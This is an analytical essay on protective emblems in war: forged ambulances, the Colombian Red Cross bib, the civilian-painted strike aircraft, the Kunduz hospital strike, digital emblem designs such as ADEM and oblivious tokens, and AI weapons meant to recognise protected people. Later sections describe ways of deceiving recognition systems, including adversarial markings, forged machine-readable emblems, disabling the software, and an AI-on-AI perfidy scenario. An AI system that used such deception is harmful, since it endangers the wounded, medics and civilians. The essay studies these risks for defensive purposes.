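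Suppose an army learns that two of the 100 ambulances in a city are carrying fighters, but not which two. The sign is still very good evidence, because any one ambulance has a 98 per cent chance of being genuine. By the rule for firing on silent contacts, shooting at all of them makes sense only if letting one carload of fighters pass is more than 49 times as bad as destroying a real ambulance.

The objection is that this rule rewards forgers. As with IFF, the rate of forgery depends on the rule. If the other ambulances keep their protection after every discovery, fighters will go on using them, and the share carrying fighters may rise from two in a hundred to fifty. At that point the army should fire if letting a carload of fighters through is even slightly worse than destroying a real ambulance.

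But withdrawing protection from every ambulance would penalize later drivers and their patients rather than the fighters who have already ridden in the two ambulances. It would also let a single abuser, or anyone willing to stage an abuse, strip every hospital in the war of its protection. Protocol I rules this out. It forbids reprisals against the wounded and their medics, and one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

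Instead, the law targets whoever abuses the sign. Soldiers can stop and search a suspicious ambulance, the ambulance can lose its protection if it is carrying fighters, and a court can try the people responsible. This answers the objection well at a checkpoint, but less well for a pilot, who can't search anything, or in a war where forgery is common and goes unprosecuted. In those cases, the soldiers who respect the sign bear the risk, and only the fear of punishment limits forgery.

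### The bib in Colombia

On 2 July 2008, Colombian military intelligence agents posing as an international humanitarian group flew into the jungle and persuaded FARC guerrillas to hand over 15 hostages, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt and three American contractors. One agent wore a bib with the ICRC's emblem.

President Álvaro Uribe admitted this two weeks later, after CNN reported on photographs of the man. According to the CNN story reproduced in the ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem*, Uribe said the officer had panicked when he saw so many guerrillas as the helicopter came in to land, and had put the bib on over his jacket. But CNN's source said the photographs were taken before take-off. Uribe apologized to the ICRC and indicated that there would be no official sanction.

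A video that became public on 4 August supported the source by showing the man wearing the emblem before the operation started. Human Rights Watch (2008) said this suggested deliberate misuse from the beginning. Swissinfo's *ICRC “deplores” improper use of emblem* reported that the ICRC deplored the use of its emblem if the images were authentic. The Defence Ministry announced a new inquiry and reversed its decision to give the team Colombia's highest decoration, according to the news agency IPS.

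César, the guerrilla commander the team deceived, described a more thorough imitation. He told IPS through his lawyer that two men had the ICRC logo on their T-shirts and two others had the words "International Red Cross". He also recognized the helicopters' white paint and red stripe from television coverage of genuine hostage releases earlier that year. César had reasons to stress how well the state had fooled him, and the published pictures confirm only one bib. But if he was right about the helicopters, the emblem was one of several copied markers, and nobody can say how much it contributed to the deception.

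A lawyer whom CNN consulted thought the use of the emblem in the Colombian rescue could be a war crime, but improper use is much easier to establish. Colombia's war was internal, so the second Additional Protocol applied. It forbids improper use of the emblem but does not define perfidy. Even under Protocol I, perfidious use of the emblem is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury, and nobody died in the rescue.

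The case gives little reason to think that penalties deter misuse. Fifteen people gained their freedom, some after years in captivity, and the known penalties were an apology and some lost medals. The risk fell on aid workers who had taken no part, because the next armed group might not believe them.

Trust in the real Red Cross seems to have survived. The ICRC's *Colombia* (2008) announced that the FARC had handed eight civilians to the ICRC on 23 July, three weeks after the rescue. The ICRC's *Brazil* (2009) reports that the FARC released six more people to the ICRC and a Colombian civic group in February 2009, and that Brazil supplied the helicopters and crew. A helicopter with the ICRC's logo carried one of the six, a former provincial governor, to safety.

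This is better evidence for the organization's reputation than for its emblem. The July release followed a request from the FARC itself and a confidential dialogue with the ICRC, so the guerrillas knew whom to expect and had better reasons than a painted logo to trust the people who came.

### A military aircraft in civilian paint

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The first strike killed nine people, and a second killed two survivors at the wreck. Four months later, Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the aircraft had civilian-looking paint, no military markings, and munitions hidden inside the fuselage. Its transponder was broadcasting a military identity, but the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive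 it.

The Washington Post confirmed the main points the same day. Its report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026), added that the plane already had this paint and wasn't repainted for the strike. The Pentagon replied that all its aircraft go through legal review. The military has since used recognizable aircraft for these attacks.

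Two retired military lawyers thought this could be perfidy. Steven Lepper, formerly of the Air Force, said it was a war crime if the disguise kept the people on the boat from realizing they should flee or surrender. Todd Huntley, formerly of the Navy, thought it lawful to arm such a plane for self-defence, but distinguished that from relying on its civilian look to attack.

*Perfidious planes?* (2026), on Duke University's Lawfire blog, defends the military, arguing that paint alone is not perfidy because the attacker must specifically intend to betray the enemy's belief in a legal protection. The boat had turned back before the strike, and a source quoted in an earlier New York Times article said that those aboard had spotted a military aircraft. The post also argues that someone planning to pose as a civilian would be unlikely to broadcast a military identity.

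An analysis on the legal site Just Security also concludes that the strike was not perfidy. It argues that the United States was not in an armed conflict with drug traffickers, so the rule on perfidy did not apply and the killings were unlawful anyway. If there had been an armed conflict, the attack might still have broken a separate rule that only aircraft with military markings may carry out attacks.

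The case for perfidy is weak on the published evidence, mainly because so little of it shows intent. A plane can easily catch a boat, so the plane's crew had no obvious need for a disguise. The transponder is weaker evidence against perfidy than *Perfidious planes?* suggests. It shows that the crew was not hiding from other aircraft or air traffic controllers, but people on the boat could not read its signal, and the only marker they could see was the paint.

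The Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved killing the passengers as well as sinking the boat. This fits badly with Just Security's other argument, that the target may have been the boat and its cargo rather than the crew.

The survivors' fate depended on a different sign. Video showed them waving their arms and looking skyward. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the strike, told lawmakers that he had looked for a gesture of surrender, such as a waved cloth or raised arms, and had not seen one. The title *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) is harsh, but it identifies the error. In war, the shipwrecked are protected because they are in danger at sea and are not fighting. They don't have to surrender, so the lack of a recognizable gesture should not have counted against them.

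The administration calls the people on the boats combatants. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reported that a Pentagon report published in August counted no civilians among those killed in the strikes. If the attackers had applied Article 50's presumption, anyone whose role was in doubt would have counted as a civilian. The strikes and the dispute over their legality have continued. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reported that a strike on 30 November killed six people.

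### A real hospital that nobody recognized

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for half an hour on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. By MSF's count, 42 people died, including 14 of its staff. Nobody had forged or misused a protective sign.

The crew believed it was attacking a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains that the hospital generally matched the target's physical description. MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates, and the military had entered them on its No Strike List, a database of places its forces must not attack. The crew did not have ready access to the list.

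Geographical Imaginations' *Killing over Kunduz* (2016), a close reading of the military's redacted investigation, traces the information further. The hospital had been on the list for a year, but nobody consulted the list when approving the ground troops' plans. One special operations headquarters learned of the hospital only by chance, while looking for places to treat its own casualties. On the evening of 2 October, a few hours before the attack, an officer emailed the hospital's location to the gunship, but one of the aircraft's communications systems had failed and the message never arrived. The radio was working, but nobody used it to give the crew the location when they did not acknowledge the email.

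Central Command also found no internationally recognized symbol on the Kunduz hospital, such as a red cross or red crescent, that the crew could readily see at night. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes the Kunduz hospital, and hospitals that a Saudi-led coalition hit in Yemen, as displaying a red crescent. For Kunduz, the military's finding seems more reliable because it is more specific, although a sign could have been there without the crew seeing it.

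Devitt and colleagues also point out that a coloured sign may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, as many now do. Such sensors register heat rather than colour, so red and white paint at the same temperature can look alike. The ICRC recognized in the 1970s that a visual sign alone was no longer enough, and the annex to Protocol I allows lit emblems and materials that technical sensors can detect. Hospitals do not have to use them, and a hospital improvised in a barn is unlikely to have any.

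The legal safeguards did not help the hospital. Its staff were treating wounded Taliban fighters, which is not a harmful act under Article 13, and MSF insisted in its review that a functioning hospital "cannot simply lose its protection". Even if the Americans had suspected misuse, they would have had to give a warning first. But the warning rule protects a hospital only if the attacker knows it is one. MSF staff began telephoning American officials 11 minutes after the firing started, and the message took another 19 minutes to reach someone who realized what the gunship was hitting and stopped it.

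Deterrence does not work well against mistakes either. The American commander concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but the military did not call the attack a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people faced possible discipline, and the penalties included reprimands and removal from command. Such penalties may make crews more careful, but they don't help them recognize a hospital. Human error caused the vast majority of the more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm that Devitt and colleagues cite.

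The military's most useful change was to load the No Strike List onto aircraft before take-off, which U.S. Central Command announced in *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) also recommended backup plans for failed communications. If the list had been on board, the Kunduz crew could have checked the building's position against it without an email, a radio call or a visible sign.

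A list of protected sites goes out of date. It leaves out a hospital that opened this morning and still protects a building that the medics left last week. It also gives an army the hospitals' exact locations. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times investigations that found deliberate Russian and Syrian attacks on medical facilities. When an attacker targets hospitals deliberately, giving it accurate coordinates may do more harm than marking them with a sign nobody can see.

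## Digital emblems that can be checked

A painted red cross can't mark a patient database. A hack of Red Cross servers holding data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people made headlines in 2022, as Seydtaghia recalls in *ICRC launches a digital emblem*. That November the ICRC proposed a digital version of its emblem, which would show militaries and other hackers that they had entered the computers of a medical facility or a Red Cross office.

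The law already covers those computers. D'Cunha and Vignati write that a party to a war breaks the law by deleting or encrypting patient data, interfering with medical equipment or compromising the ICRC's databases. The digital emblem would let an attacker who wants to obey the law recognize what to leave alone, but it would add no legal protection and would not keep anyone out. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeats an ICRC example in which one state's malware spreads by itself through the computers that manage an enemy's military supplies. The attackers discover that some of the machines carry digital emblems and belong to a hospital, so they change the malware to avoid those machines.

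### What the emblem has to do

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes internet standards, set up a working group on digital emblems in 2025. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft still in progress, lists the group's requirements and names three roles. The issuer is the organization that runs the marked system, such as a hospital. The authorizing entity is a body with the authority to let the hospital use the emblem, such as its government. The validator is whoever checks the emblem, typically an armed force that has already picked the system as a possible target.

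Most of the requirements follow from the position of the validator, the party checking the emblem. An army will spare marked systems only if it is confident that no one can fake the marker to protect military targets, so it must be able to authenticate the emblem. It must also be able to confirm that the issuer made the emblem for that particular system, because otherwise a genuine emblem copied from a hospital to an arms depot would pass the check.

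The army must also be able to check for an emblem without anyone noticing. If a server's operators could see someone looking for one, they would know that an attack might be coming, and they could even put up an emblem just to get that warning. The check would give away the army making it, much as wartime IFF replies gave away the aircraft that sent them. A painted cross never had this problem, because looking at a roof doesn't alert the people inside.

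Displaying an emblem can also endanger the hospital, because an attacker who ignores the law can use emblems to find medical systems. The draft accepts that an emblem may make an attack more likely, so the hospital must be able to remove it. In the January version of the draft, by Deccio, Fainchtein and colleagues (2026), an emblem counted as removed if a check no longer found one. By July, it counted as removed only if nobody could work out that the system had ever carried an emblem. That is hard to achieve with a signed message, since anybody who saved a copy still has it. The draft leaves each design to specify when such later discovery is acceptable.

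The ICRC also wants digital emblems to work without a central body that controls them or hands them out, as painted ones do. Such a body would react more slowly to events near a hospital, and both sides in a war would have to trust it. But without one, each army must decide for itself whose authorizations to accept.

Finally, the system has to deal with stolen cryptographic keys, either by cancelling them or by making credentials expire quickly. A thief with a hospital's key could forge a far more convincing emblem than someone could with paint. Short lifetimes have the same drawback as frequent changes of IFF key, because a hospital that loses power or its technicians may fail to renew its credentials in time, and its server would then look unmarked.

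### One hospital server

Felix Linker and David Basin proposed the best-developed design in *ADEM* (2023), short for "an authentic digital emblem". It relies on digital signatures, which the signer makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the procedure, which would work like this for one hospital server:

1. The hospital creates a main pair of keys, called root keys. It obtains a website certificate that contains a fingerprint of the public key, and the certificate goes into public logs that anyone can inspect.
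2. The government signs an endorsement, which confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can restrict which systems the hospital marks and how long each emblem lasts.
3. The hospital signs an emblem that names the server by its domain name or network address, with a start and an end date.
4. The hospital publishes the emblem and the endorsement, for example through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up network addresses.
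5. An enemy cyber unit considering an attack on the server fetches both documents. It checks the signatures and dates, confirms that the emblem stays within the limits of the endorsement, and looks for the hospital's key in the public logs.

The unit gets a graded result, not a simple yes or no.

| Result | What the unit has learned |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | Somebody published an emblem |
| Invalid | A required check failed |
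| Signed | Someone with a particular key issued the emblem |
| Organizational | The key belongs to the organization that the emblem names |
| Endorsed | Another organization confirms that this one may issue emblems |

The last three results also come in "trusted" and "untrusted" versions, depending on whether the unit already trusts the relevant key. Linker strongly recommends against accepting an emblem that is only signed if the unit doesn't trust the key. The "signed" grade exists for emergencies, when a hospital can tell people its key but has no time to set up the rest.

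The specification treats a server as marked if checking its emblem gives any result other than "invalid", so an unsigned emblem still signals protection even though anyone could have typed it. This makes sense if a digital emblem works like a painted one, which indicates a legal status and leaves the soldier to decide whether to believe it. But it gives a cautious army little help in making that decision.

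An "untrusted" result may also be common in war. Linker suggests that a military unit could trust the keys of its own state and its allies, but those authorities are the least likely to have endorsed an enemy hospital. The design addresses this by allowing several endorsements at once, from humanitarian organizations as well as governments. A hospital would benefit from an endorsement by an organization that the other side already deals with.

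The hospital is less likely to notice an army's check if many other people make the same one. The requirements draft permits a design in which validators go unnoticed because enough others are also checking. Those others could be security companies and researchers who routinely look up emblems. An army's lookup would stand out if hardly anyone but attackers made them.

### When the administrator cheats

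ADEM assumes that whoever runs the marked system is honest. Liskij and colleagues drop that assumption and consider a protected computer that a neutral organization owns but one of the warring states administers, along with the network around it. That state can give the protected computer's address to a military machine, or relay the military machine's traffic through the protected one, much as car thieves relay a key's signal. Every signature stays valid in both cases, because a name, address or key can't show an attacker checking the emblem which physical machine is answering.

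Their alternative, the oblivious digital token, is a proof that the protected computer generates anew for each connection. The neutral organization installs a program in a secure area of the computer's processor, which other software on the machine is not supposed to read or alter. Whenever any program on the computer opens an encrypted connection to a server, the secure area takes a fingerprint of parts of that program's memory and sends the server a signed proof based on it.

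To use this, the attacker must already have a program on the machine. That program opens an ordinary-looking connection to the attacker's server, which has the expected fingerprint. A match shows that the program and the secure area are on the same computer. If the program is on a military machine whose traffic passes through the protected one, the secure area cannot measure it properly and the fingerprint does not match.

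The server must be able to test for a match without revealing that it is doing so, and without learning anything else about the computer's memory. Let w be the real fingerprint and x the attacker's expectation. The calculation uses numbers that are easy to raise to a power, although working backwards to find the power is infeasible. The connection supplies a number u, and g is a public constant. The server picks a random s and sends v = gˢ × uˣ. The secure area picks a random t and returns y = gᵗ and z = vᵗ × u⁻ʷᵗ. Putting the value of v into the formula for z gives

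z = gˢᵗ × u⁽ˣ⁻ʷ⁾ᵗ = yˢ × u⁽ˣ⁻ʷ⁾ᵗ.

If x equals w, the last factor is 1 and z equals yˢ, which the server can verify because it knows s. Otherwise, z and yˢ don't match, and the server learns nothing else. Because s is random, v looks like the random number that any server sends when an encrypted connection begins. The secure area responds to every server in the same way, so neither the secure area nor the administrator can tell which server is checking.

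Liskij and colleagues built a prototype and timed it on one laptop, averaging 1,000 runs. Setting up a connection took about 20 milliseconds without the token and 164 with it. A user opening one web page would hardly notice the difference, but a busy hospital system that opens thousands of connections might. The attacker's server answered only about 0.3 milliseconds later than an ordinary one; a longer delay could reveal the check. Both ends of each connection were on the same laptop, so the figures include computing time but not network delay.

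The team also used a proof-checking program to show that an unprotected machine cannot pass the check. The proof assumes that the secure area is not breached and that the administrator can copy only a small part of a running program's memory to another machine. Such secure areas have known weaknesses, and an administrator who extracted the key could clone the emblem. The prototype broke connections to servers running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, though the team suggests a workaround.

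I would expect the demand for a prior break-in to be the harder problem.

D'Cunha and Vignati count compromising the ICRC's databases as a violation in itself, so an army might have to break the law to find out whether the law protects a computer. The token can stop the army from doing further damage, but not from intruding. An army can avoid some of these intrusions by first looking for an ADEM emblem from outside, and Liskij and colleagues suggest that organizations use both emblems and tokens. Tokens also don't work on computers without the secure hardware or on virtual machines in a cloud.

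When a check fails, the army still doesn't know what it is looking at, just as when a transponder is silent. The administrator may have tampered with the token, or the connection may have come from a different program.

### Proving that an attacker saw the emblem

Suppose an army wrecks the hospital's server and the case reaches a court. The requirements draft describes three levels of what it calls proof of presence:

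| Level | What someone can prove afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | The emblem was there, and anyone looking could have found and verified it |
| 2 | The attacker also retrieved it |
| 3 | The attacker also verified it |

Levels 2 and 3 are incompatible with undetectable checking, according to the draft. If the hospital could prove that the army had fetched the emblem, the check must have left a trace, which might have warned the hospital in time. This conflict is harmless only when the validator has no need to hide the check. For example, a customs officer who checks the emblem on a diplomatic pouch can sign a record of the check.

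For a hospital in wartime, that leaves level 1. An officer accused of attacking the server could say that nobody on his team had seen an emblem. According to the draft, parties to a conflict are obliged to check for emblems, which weakens his defence because he would be admitting that his team failed to do so. But whether an attack was careless or intentional can decide whether prosecutors call it a war crime. A painted cross has the same limit, since a photograph of the roof doesn't show whether the pilot saw it.

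Even level 1 is hard to reconcile with removing the emblem. The hospital must be able to prove that its emblem was up on the day of the attack, but nobody else should be able to discover this once the emblem is gone. The draft gives no method for doing both.

An army that did check may also want proof, to show that it took care. Only the army can supply level 3 evidence, and Liskij and colleagues leave open how it could turn the record of a token check into proof that the army could not have forged.

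### A genuine emblem on a military server

Both designs address whether an emblem is genuine and on the right machine, but not what the machine is used for. A hospital with valid authorization could put its emblem on a server that also plans artillery fire, and an enemy who checked the emblem would get the best possible result. ADEM forbids issuers from doing this, but the validator cannot test whether they comply.

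Even an honest issuer can mark too much, because an ADEM emblem that names a network address covers every service at that address. A hospital that shares an address with an army payroll system must therefore separate the two before marking anything.

ADEM deals with abuse by making it traceable. Because the hospital's root key is in public logs, the hospital can't deny that the key is its own, or show one set of keys to its allies and another to its enemies. Anyone who finds the hospital's emblem on a military server can keep a copy as evidence. In Colombia, by contrast, investigators had to work from photographs and a video to establish when an officer had put on a Red Cross bib.

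In such a case, the signature shows that someone used the hospital's key, but the hospital can say the key was stolen. The signature doesn't show that the server was military, and the witness to that may be an enemy hacker with a strong motive to lie. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) raises the question of why anyone should trust an emblem if nobody can recognize or punish its misuse. ADEM makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but punishment still depends largely on states, including the state that benefited from the misuse.

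Armies can sanction a government that endorses military servers without going to court, by no longer trusting its key. The law would still protect the government's honest hospitals, but those armies would no longer trust their emblems unless the hospitals also had endorsements from elsewhere. This raises the same difficulty as withdrawing protection from every ambulance because two carried fighters.

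### The state of the standard

The IETF has not yet chosen ADEM or any other design. The working group's charter, in *Digital Emblems (diem)*, requires three documents in strict order: the requirements, an overall architecture, and a protocol for finding and checking emblems through DNS. At first, the charter covers only systems with domain names, which leaves out some equipment a hospital might want to mark.

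The group had planned a last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025. Slides from its meeting on 23 July 2026, published by the IETF (2026), show that the last call was under way and that the chairs hoped to move on to the architecture. Work on the architecture was at an early stage. In March, Rosenberg (2026), also titled *Digital Emblems*, offered thoughts on it but expressly proposed no particular architecture. In July, Jensen (2026) followed with an individual draft, *DIEM Architecture Example*. The ADEM specification was also an individual submission.

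The ICRC has made faster public progress. It scheduled the launch of the project's second phase for 9 July 2026, and Burkhalter (2026) reported in *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* that it had unveiled a prototype. On 2 November it presented the project at a conference in Wuzhen, China, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). Once the technical standards are ready, it intends to work with states to add the emblem to the law of war, by amending an existing treaty or adopting new provisions.

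## Weapons that are meant to recognize protected people

An emblem, whether digital or painted, helps only if it is noticed, and a missile flying to a set of coordinates may not detect either kind. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, asked why a weapon that already carries a camera should not recognize a red cross and break off the attack its operator had ordered. They were replying to campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a further human decision. They argued that a ban on all AI in weapons would also rule out software that could catch some of the mistakes people make with ordinary weapons.

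### A machine that can only refuse

The proposal is called MinAI, for minimally-just AI. The software cannot choose a target or start an attack. After people select the target, as they do now, it checks the target area for a short list of things it must not attack: protective signs, protected places, people who are surrendering and people too badly wounded to fight. If it finds one that the planners did not expect, it calls off the attack.

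MaxAI, the maximally-just alternative, would also judge when force is right. The most advanced attempt Galliott and Scholz knew of was Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It has to judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, which is a much broader problem than finding a red cross in a picture. Galliott and Scholz thought such a system was a distant goal and a riskier one, because a machine that weighs competing values has more ways to make a fatal mistake.

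Devitt, Scholz and colleagues list eight combinations of what the target is, what the operator believes it is and what the machine classifies it as. In six of them the machine changes nothing, because the operator does not order an attack or the machine does not classify the target as protected. In one of the other two, the operator mistakenly orders an attack on a hospital and the machine stops it. In the other, the operator rightly orders an attack on a tank, but the machine blocks it because it misclassifies the tank as protected, which is the error a forger tries to cause.

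Suppose operators order 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on protected people or places by mistake, and the machine recognizes and stops 16 of those 20. It also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the other 980, or about 10. If missing an enemy counts as one unit of harm and hitting a protected target counts as nine, the machine prevents 144 units of harm and causes about 10. Forged markers would make it wrongly stop more attacks. If forgeries and ordinary errors together blocked 144 of the 980, or about 15 per cent, the machine would cause as much harm as it prevents and would no longer be worth having.

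### What the trials left out

Those numbers are invented, and the published trials give no real ones. In the first trial that Devitt and colleagues describe, a standard object detector drew boxes around tents, trucks and red crosses in video of a mobile military hospital. If a cross lay inside a tent's outline, the software could infer that the cross was on the tent. Two companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, ran the trials on surrender. Their detector identified a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands and a rifle lying apart from them. The team suggests that later versions could recognize a sequence in which someone holding a gun drops it and then raises both hands.

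The results are all pictures in which the detector was right. They don't include a count of the surrendering people it missed or the fighters it wrongly cleared, and they don't cover darkness, smoke or long range. The surrender pictures are highly magnified, which suggests range could be a problem. Nobody in the trials was trying to fool the software. The proposed sequence would also miss a soldier whose gun was never in view, or one too badly hurt to raise his arms.

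The trials also did not test whether operators make better decisions when these labels appear on their screens. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that people assume the labels help, but that there is no evidence of this yet.

Galliott and Scholz did consider deliberate trickery. Someone might paint a pattern that software recognizes as a red cross but people don't notice, or add marks that look like weathering and stop the software from recognizing a real one. Two experiments with altered stop signs reassured them. The signs fooled a classifier, which labels an already cropped picture, every time, but a detector, which has to find the sign in a scene, recognized them every time. That comparison is now old, and a 2025 study of ships, described below, found a detector that was much easier to fool.

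Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) criticizes targeting algorithms for still failing to recognize protected emblems. Its examples include a 2024 Israeli strike on a visibly marked World Central Kitchen convoy and a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he had loaded water jugs into his car. Emblem recognition is a good but narrow precaution. A detector trained only on the red cross and its equivalents would not recognize the charity's logo, and a man loading water may not be displaying any sign.

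### Reading a body

DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian troops near Kharkiv surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot from Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, with no Ukrainian soldiers in the area. Presumably, people watching through the cameras recognized the surrender, but an autonomous weapon would have to recognize one without human help.

Research on reading intentions from posture is not yet close to recognizing surrender. *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure* (Marcu, Costea and colleagues, 2026) covers ten messages that a body can convey to a robot at a distance, such as "come to me", "go away" and "we have a deal", but not surrender. The gestures were recorded indoors with three performers.

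Their more useful contribution concerns when to distrust the answer. The model predicts how the person will move next, labels its own prediction, and repeats this ten times. If the label stays the same, the model is more likely to be right, but only up to a limit. Let f_r be the factor by which the classifier favours the correct label over the most likely confusion, and f_g the factor by which the predicted movement favours the correct kind of motion. As the number of consistent steps grows, the probability that the label is correct approaches

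f_r × f_g / (1 + f_r × f_g).

If both factors are 3, the limit is 90 per cent. If both are 1.1, it is about 55 per cent, so a model can be perfectly consistent and still do little better than chance. Raising an arm to surrender may be that easy to confuse with raising an arm to throw a grenade. The method also does not address feigned surrender, where a model can label the movement correctly and still be wrong about whether the soldier is surrendering.

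Other recent research aims to find wounded people in order to help them. *ATRACT* (2026) and *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) both concern robotic systems for casualty triage. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) presents a hypothetical scenario in which a drone finds wounded soldiers near a demilitarized zone and an AI assistant then tells the operator that there is no valid target.

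Good results in recognizing casualties for rescue would not carry over to weapons. Few people would bother to deceive a rescue robot, which only wastes a trip if it mistakes a resting soldier for a casualty. But a weapon that makes the same mistake spares an armed soldier, so soldiers have a reason to lie still when they hear the weapon coming.

### An emblem for other sensors

*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two British armoured vehicles of the same model, one for engineers and one for medics, which are hard to tell apart except by small painted crosses. It also describes an artillery shell that searches for targets on its own and attacks when two of three features (shape, material and temperature) match. An armoured ambulance would probably match all three.

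*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* proposes a sign that several kinds of sensor can detect. A hospital would transmit a beacon, which would take priority over every other signal an approaching weapon received. The weapon would locate the beacon and look up its position in a database of protected sites. It would then query an electronic tag at the hospital and turn away if it received the right answer. If the weapon could not reach the database, a person might have to decide.

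Like a digital emblem, a beacon can guide attackers who ignore the law. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, addressed that worry about digital emblems in an interview with Swissinfo. He said that some people might have feared in 1864 that marked ambulances would attract more fire, but that the opposite proved true. That is encouraging where most attackers want to obey the law, but it is little evidence of how those who attack hospitals on purpose will behave.

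Most protected people carry no emblem, so the proposal adds recognition from posture. Developers would collect ordinary and thermal drone footage, by day and by night, and train a model to separate combatants from everyone else. If the model identified a protected person, the weapon would abort the attack or ask its operator. Judging by posture is difficult because a soldier lying on the ground may be wounded or hiding, and the team's sample pictures include both. This part of the 2023 paper is a plan, with no trained model or results.

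To deter forgery, a central body would sign each emblem and could cancel it. The team suggests the ICRC for this, although the ICRC wants its digital emblem to work without any such body. The signer could also cancel every emblem belonging to a side that cheats, which would be a strong deterrent but would leave that side's genuine hospitals unmarked. Storage is also a problem, because a standard digital certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and a simple tag holds about one.

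Misuse of a radio emblem would be harder to prove than misuse of a painted one, because nobody can photograph a radio signal. A drone with a poor connection might turn away from a false emblem, and its owners might never learn there was anything to investigate. The team also expects that an enemy could jam a hospital's beacon, and that an army could disable the recognition software and blame a fault.

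### Tagging weapons and sparing everyone else

Wounded soldiers and medics on foot can't carry a radar beacon, so *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* proposes putting a radio tag on every hand-held weapon instead. Autonomous weapons would then spare anyone without a tag.

Changing what happens to people without a marker also changes who benefits from cheating.

| Rule | Who gains from a false marker | Who gains from hiding or blocking one | Who suffers when a marker fails |
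|---|---|---|---|
| Spare whoever shows a protective sign | Fighters who want to be spared | Attackers who want an excuse to hit a hospital | The hospital |
| Attack whoever gives no friendly reply | Enemies | Enemies who jam friendly replies | Friends; civilians never had a marker |
| Attack only whoever carries a weapon tag | Anyone who wants civilians attacked | Fighters | The attacker, who lets an armed enemy go |

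The tagged-weapon rule is the safest of the three for a child or an unconscious civilian, who need not do or own anything to be protected. It is also the easiest to cheat, because a fighter only has to get rid of his tag rather than steal a key or copy a sign.

A soldier has every reason to remove the tag from his rifle, because the tag is there to mark him as a target. Even if two armies agreed to use tags, each army's soldiers would be safer without them, whatever the other side did. The agreement would hold only if someone could inspect the rifles on both sides. The proposal already requires every manufacturer to fit tags and every army to add them to the weapons it has, and inspection would be an additional requirement.

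Binding is also weak, because the tag identifies a gun while the rule concerns a person. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, the tag beside him still responds and could mark him as a target. A hospital guard lawfully carrying a light weapon would also count as a target.

The default also affects how commanders treat their own wounded. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* cites reports that Russian commanders have sent some of their wounded forward as "meat probes" to draw fire and reveal Ukrainian positions. It predicts that faster automated targeting will make this more tempting. Weapons that reliably spared the wounded would make them useless as bait, but would also give healthy soldiers a reason to pretend to be hurt.

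### Predictable restraint

The strongest argument for automatic deference is that the operator may be misinformed. At Kunduz, an emblem detector would probably not have helped because no emblem was visible, but a weapon that checked its aim against stored hospital locations might have blocked the strike.

The counterargument is that the more reliably a weapon respects protective signs, the more an enemy gains by imitating them. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, calls this a "compliance paradox". It gives the hypothetical example of a convoy of robot vehicles whose transponder codes, movements and registry entries all mark it as medical. The defenders' software recommends holding fire, and minutes later the convoy releases attack drones. A trick that fools one machine may work on every copy of it, even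 if it might not fool every soldier.

Galliott and Scholz partly answer this by having MinAI respond only to protected objects that planners did not expect. If planners have already seen a cross and judged it false, MinAI does not interfere. It logs each refusal, so planners can ask the Red Cross whether it has anything at that spot and then order the attack again. A painted cross on a fixed depot might therefore work only once, but one on a vehicle that moves every night could work for much longer. The same rule endangers real hospitals, because MinAI will not stop an attack on a hospital whose emblem planners have wrongly judged false.

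Having a person review each refusal would also help, if there is time. The reviewer would often be the operator whose mistake the machine caught, but they would now have a new fact, such as a cross on the roof. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that American policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. It also notes that autonomous systems may act out of contact, or faster than a commander can intervene. Human Flag, an advocacy project, argues that human supervision becomes nominal at such speeds and that built-in recognition of surrender may be the only safeguard quick enough to work. If so, a person could not catch a false surrender in time either.

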